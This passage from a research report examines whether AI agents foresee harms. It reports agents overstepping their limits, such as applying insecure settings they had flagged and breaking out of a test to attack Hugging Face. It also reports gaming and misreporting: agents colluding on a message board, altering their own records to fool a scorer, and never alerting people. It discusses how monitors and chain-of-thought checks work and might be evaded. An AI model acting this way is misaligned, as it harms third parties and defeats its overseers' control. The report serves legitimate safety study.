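Suppose five models predict that an hour with the door open will bring the store to 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 degrees, and the limit is 7. The plan attracts a curious robot because the models disagree. Their average of 6 would be acceptable, but the robot is not allowed to try the plan because the worst prediction is 8. It can instead open the door for a shorter time, if no model then predicts more than 7. What it learns might narrow the predictions for the full hour to between 5.5 and 6.5 degrees, and the robot could then show that the full hour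 is safe and be allowed to try it.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode and eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach this way. They assume that the world's dynamics are smooth, that the models' uncertainty is well calibrated and that the agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe.

One of their experiments comes close to isolating weight. On a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart, they compared ActSafe with OPAX, an agent that seeks out states where its model is uncertain, without any constraint. On the pendulum, both covered the possible states well, but OPAX crossed the safety boundary, while ActSafe never did in ten episodes of learning. A third version kept ActSafe's method but planned only with its average prediction, and it was unsafe too. So constraining a predicted harm wasn't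 enough when the agent ignored the uncertainty in its predictions. ActSafe's caution also left it with a lower task reward than the other two.

This comparison supports both readings more directly than the filters do. Curiosity without a constraint led to the harm, while much the same curiosity with a constraint improved the model without causing that harm. But the comparison measured harm during exploration and didn't test whether the finished models would have made any agent more careful later. The researchers also supplied the cost function.

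For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues relaxed the requirements by not counting unsafe behavior during the agent's first 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total. After that, the agent broke its constraints much less than earlier methods did. On three navigation tasks with rare rewards, it greatly outperformed an agent without curiosity and exceeded its limit on unsafe behavior only once. On another task with rare rewards, an agent that explored with random actions learned a worse model, even though it was free to behave unsafely.

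*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, changes how the agent stays safe. The method starts with a cautious policy, taken from a simulator or from old recordings. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if it took the action and then switched to the cautious policy. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, ignoring discounting, the agent may go ahead if the estimate is 3, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 5.

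The agent trains in imagined rollouts that end at any point where the cautious policy would take over, and it then receives only the reward that policy could be expected to collect. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid risky situations whenever it could collect more reward by staying in control, whereas an external filter can leave the agent's preferences unchanged. Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires to reach a goal. Over five runs, the car learned to collect about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its safety budget throughout.

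They also criticize ActSafe's first phase, because an agent that explores without a task spends effort on behavior it won't need and may perform badly in the meantime. Their own agent pursues the task reward and an uncertainty bonus at the same time. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) goes further and reduces uncertainty only in the regions that matter for the best performance. In *ExploreVLA* (2026), a driving system earns a novelty bonus only for trajectories whose safety score passes a threshold, because crashes can also count as novel. The bonus is used to train the driving policy after the world model that measures novelty has completed an earlier stage of training.

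These designs make exploration more efficient, but they also direct it back towards the task. ActSafe's first phase gives a robot a reason to investigate anything it can't yet predict, as long as the labeled harms stay low. A robot that explores only what helps it deliver crates has less reason to discover harms that nobody has labeled. If the owner labeled only spoiled food, such a robot might never learn that the open door also ices up the cooling unit.

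## Tests and incidents with language-model agents

The cold-store robot had to soften cartons to learn that they soften. A language model can learn this from text, because it is trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, some of it about food storage. Many companies now use language models as agents. A program gives the model a task, the model outputs a command or a mouse click, the program executes it and shows the model the result, and the cycle repeats. Such an agent starts any job with a lot of knowledge that the job doesn't require, so it seems similar to the curious robot, except that it learned from text.

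Predicting text is like a curiosity objective in that neither targets a particular task, but a language model doesn't choose its training data and gets no reward for seeking out what it predicts badly. It learns mostly from descriptions of actions, not from taking them, so it may not learn what its own next command will do. Unlike curiosity, text can also teach a model which outcomes count as harms, because it contains people's judgments. People who write about spoiled food, for example, usually treat it as a loss. Developers then train the model to behave well, which gives some harms weight in its decisions. Language-model agents therefore can't show what curiosity does by itself. They are more useful for studying agents that probably have information about a harm, including that it is one, but may not act on that information.

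Most of these agents write out some reasoning before they act, but what they write is also imperfect evidence of what they represent. A model may write that a command is insecure because its training text often pairs that command with a warning, even if no forecast of the consequences affects its choice. It may also represent a harm and write nothing about it. A written warning shows that an overseer could have foreseen the harm, but it is weaker evidence that the agent did.

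### Agents that state a risk and go ahead

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. They tested for *blind goal-directedness*, a tendency to pursue a request whether or not it is safe, sensible or possible. The agents attempted 90 tasks on a virtual machine. Another language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had intended to do something undesirable and whether it had fully carried out that intention. The table gives averages over nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

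| Kind of task | Example | Undesirable intention | Fully carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm shows only in context | Post the contents of a file as a comment, when the file contains a death threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| The request leaves out details | Run the script that tidies a folder, when there are two scripts and the wrong one deletes every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The request is contradictory or impossible | Protect confidential files by letting every user read and change them | 87.4% | 28.9% |
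| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably brought out the behavior. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The agents went wrong in different ways. An agent that ran a script without opening it made no real forecast of the result, although it could have read the script first. In the death-threat task, GPT-4.1 copied the threat into its notes and then wrote only about where to click. According to Shayegani and colleagues, agents refuse when the same words appear in the request itself, so they can evidently recognize the harm when they attend to it.

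Other cases come closer to the second reading. One user asked for the insecure file permissions in the table. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this setting would let anyone read and change the files, recommended a safer one, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but went ahead because the user had asked. The researchers found these examples by reading the records and don't report how often such cases occur.

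The researchers also added instructions telling the agent to consider safety, privacy and feasibility. A longer version also told it to pause and reflect before every step. With the longer version, the rate of undesirable intentions fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. The instructions contained no information about files or scripts, so the models must already have had knowledge they weren't using. The experiment doesn't show whether the instructions led the agents to make forecasts or to give more weight to forecasts they were already making. Some agents given the instructions described the harm more explicitly but still caused it.

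A low rate of completed harm can also reflect a lack of skill. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model, formed undesirable intentions in 88.8% of tasks but carried them out in only 17.7%, because it was bad at operating the computer. DeepSeek-R1 formed them in 95.5% and carried them out in 57.7%. In this report's terms, the harms were less reachable for Llama, but they weighed no more in its choices than in DeepSeek-R1's.

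Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes an agent whose prediction affected its choice. In a text adventure, the agent could earn points by killing a character. It worked out which action would kill the character but declined to take it because it had been instructed to behave ethically. Instructions were less effective in another of Pan's experiments, where GPT-4 repeatedly revised social-media posts to attract more engagement. The posts became more toxic over time, even when GPT-4 was instructed to avoid toxicity.

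### Tools that declare their effects

If an agent's problem is that it doesn't work out the consequences of an action, a developer can supply them. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office called EffectWorld with 18 tools for handling email, calendars, contacts and tasks. Each tool has a declaration of what it does to the world:

| Declared effect | Meaning | Rule for the agent |
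|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer and touches nothing | Don't use it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Read what is there first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Propose it and wait for the user to agree |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to the sender's mailbox. An impact penalty that measured changes to the mailbox would be nearly the same for a harmless email and a disastrous one.

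A program checks each agent by replaying its actions against the declarations, so the test doesn't depend on a second model's judgment. The agent's instructions explicitly require it to confirm before any irreversible action. On the main set of test tasks, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times.

Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on examples of correct behavior, which raised its completion rate on the main tasks from 53% to 99%. In a simulated online shop with tools it had never seen, the rate rose from 74% to 83%. But the model asked for confirmation much less often when the tools were new, because it had learned to associate asking with particular tool names rather than with irreversible actions.

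The model's input doesn't normally include the declarations, so the researchers tried adding them to the tool descriptions. This increased confirmation on unfamiliar tools only a little, so telling a small model that an action is irreversible apparently isn't enough to make it treat the action with care. Training the model to avoid examples of bad actions was no better than training it more on good ones.

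The results may not carry over to larger models, although those also act unsafely. Kovalenko and Redchych cite ClawsBench, a 2026 benchmark in which agents working with simulated email, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7–33% of runs.

Neither EffectWorld nor the desktop tasks require an agent to predict an action's harm before it can act, so an agent that behaved badly may have made no prediction. To test prediction directly, researchers could ask an agent what an action would lead to, record its answer, and then include the same action in an ordinary job. They would also need a control group of agents that weren't asked, since the question itself might make an agent more careful.

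### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got around these controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

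OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The same day, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

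Many of the agents had tasks that they probably couldn't do as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer. This fits an earlier experiment by Pan, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions the more errors they tried to get around. The agents searched their surroundings because something blocked their goal, without needing a curiosity reward, and the search made new harms reachable.

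### What the agents expected

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of each run and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit those answers. But OpenAI had never set up such a check, and METR understands that the agents could have earned perfect scores with the answers they already had.

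Most of them joined the attack to learn more about this scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. About 60 joined mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

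If the agents had known how the scorer really worked, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. That knowledge could have prevented the harm by making the attack pointless, but it wouldn't have made the agents any more concerned about Hugging Face.

METR found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and it found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. These records weigh against Fortune's (2026) report in July that the models might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. On either account of their motives, the agents mostly foresaw the damage to Hugging Face rather than intending it, in the sense that the trolley problem illustrates.

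Other predictions did change what the agents did. One agent planned an experiment that might have revealed how the scorer worked. It estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its own task, so it canceled the experiment. The agents could evidently weigh predicted losses against predicted gains, but they rarely did so when the loss would fall on Hugging Face.

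There were exceptions. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it continued to use access it shouldn't have had. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the email was never sent. The agent that asked and the one that objected were both using a computer system that other agents had already broken into. Like the small model that asked for confirmation only with familiar tools, they seem to have applied a rule to a case they recognized but not to the larger harm.

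METR also searched the records for agents that had considered alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which did. Some reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to report it. Some posted about it on the message board instead.

### What overseers saw, and when

People at OpenAI had evidence of similar behavior well before the break-in, which took place between July 11 and 13. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

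| Date | What people learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing went on |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were leaving each other messages on a shared service | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
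| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of that service | Took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert, and evidence shared with Hugging Face, pointed to OpenAI's agents | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

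Responders therefore knew about the agents' messages two weeks before the break-in, but OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until nine days after it began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents hadn't understood how significant the messages were.

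The conditions for avoiding a harm apply to people as well as to agents. No overseer is on record as having predicted an attack on another company, but on June 27 responders had many of the facts from which somebody might have predicted further trouble. Either nobody made that prediction, or it wasn't enough to stop a test that OpenAI wanted to run.

### What investigators reconstructed afterwards

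Only the later investigations revealed the scale of the message board, the agents' motives and their mistake about the scorer. Even then, the evidence was hard to use. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It relied on AI agents for most of the reading and used around $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days. These AI analysts made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice.

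At least 96 of the records were also false in places, because an agent had altered the record of its own actions. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests of ways to fool the scorer, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and probing off-limits systems had both become more common during it. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Training had therefore sometimes rewarded the kind of behavior that later led to the harm, rather than just giving the harm zero weight.

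### Checks that run before an action

OpenAI also tested whether safeguards from its commercial products would have helped. One of them, auto-review, has a second model examine any action that requires special permission before it runs. The reviewer can block the action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI ran auto-review on some records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

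This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the result preliminary and gives neither an exact miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. Both matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If a check wrongly flagged one run in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Too many false alarms would therefore disrupt safe work, as a safety filter does when it refuses too many safe actions.

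Shayegani and colleagues report error rates for the model that judged their desktop agents. On a sample of 48 records, it caught every undesirable intention that human reviewers had identified, and about 9% of the intentions it flagged were false alarms. For actions that the agent had fully carried out, it missed about 5%, and about 10% of its flags were wrong. But the researchers gave this judge the whole record after the event, along with instructions on what to look for in each task. A guardrail has to work before the action runs and without a hint about the particular harm, so it would probably do worse.

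Another kind of guardrail uses declarations about tools. Kovalenko and Redchych mention POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. How well such a system works depends on the declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a survey of 98,291 tools in which declarations were common but too coarse to show what an action would do.

Instructions may also have had a large effect in OpenAI's tests. After the incident, the company measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. With the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of what it had been with the simpler instructions used in research. The model presumably still knew how to attack those systems. The instructions may have led it to respect limits it already understood, but the result can't isolate their effect because OpenAI changed the software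 at the same time.

### Written reasoning as a warning

Some of OpenAI's monitors check an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI claims that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident and improved its searches with hindsight, so the monitoring might still miss a different incident.

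It also depends on agents continuing to write openly. The agents in July worked hard to hide their actions from the automated scorer but showed little interest in hiding their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests one possibility: OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so they may have learned not to worry about who reads it. If a developer started penalizing agents for writing about cheating, they might learn to cheat without writing about it.

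Open reasoning can still be hard to interpret. The agents used a dense shorthand, and METR marked several passages whose meaning it couldn't work out. The AI analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission.

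Written reasoning is most useful to an overseer when an agent describes a harm and then ignores it. When o4-mini wrote that the file permissions were insecure, the warning didn't stop it, but an overseer who read the warning could have blocked the command. The agent's knowledge would then have affected the outcome through the overseer, as the first reading proposes. An overseer would have learned much less from GPT-4.1's notes on where to click, unless they also noticed the death threat it was copying.

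An overseer can sometimes look for information that an agent doesn't write down. Pan trained a second model to answer plain-language questions about a language model's internal activations. The second model outperformed earlier methods of reading activations and could identify instructions and personas that the researchers had hidden from it. The tests mostly used Llama 3 models and covered a model's role or instructions, not the effects it predicted for its next action.
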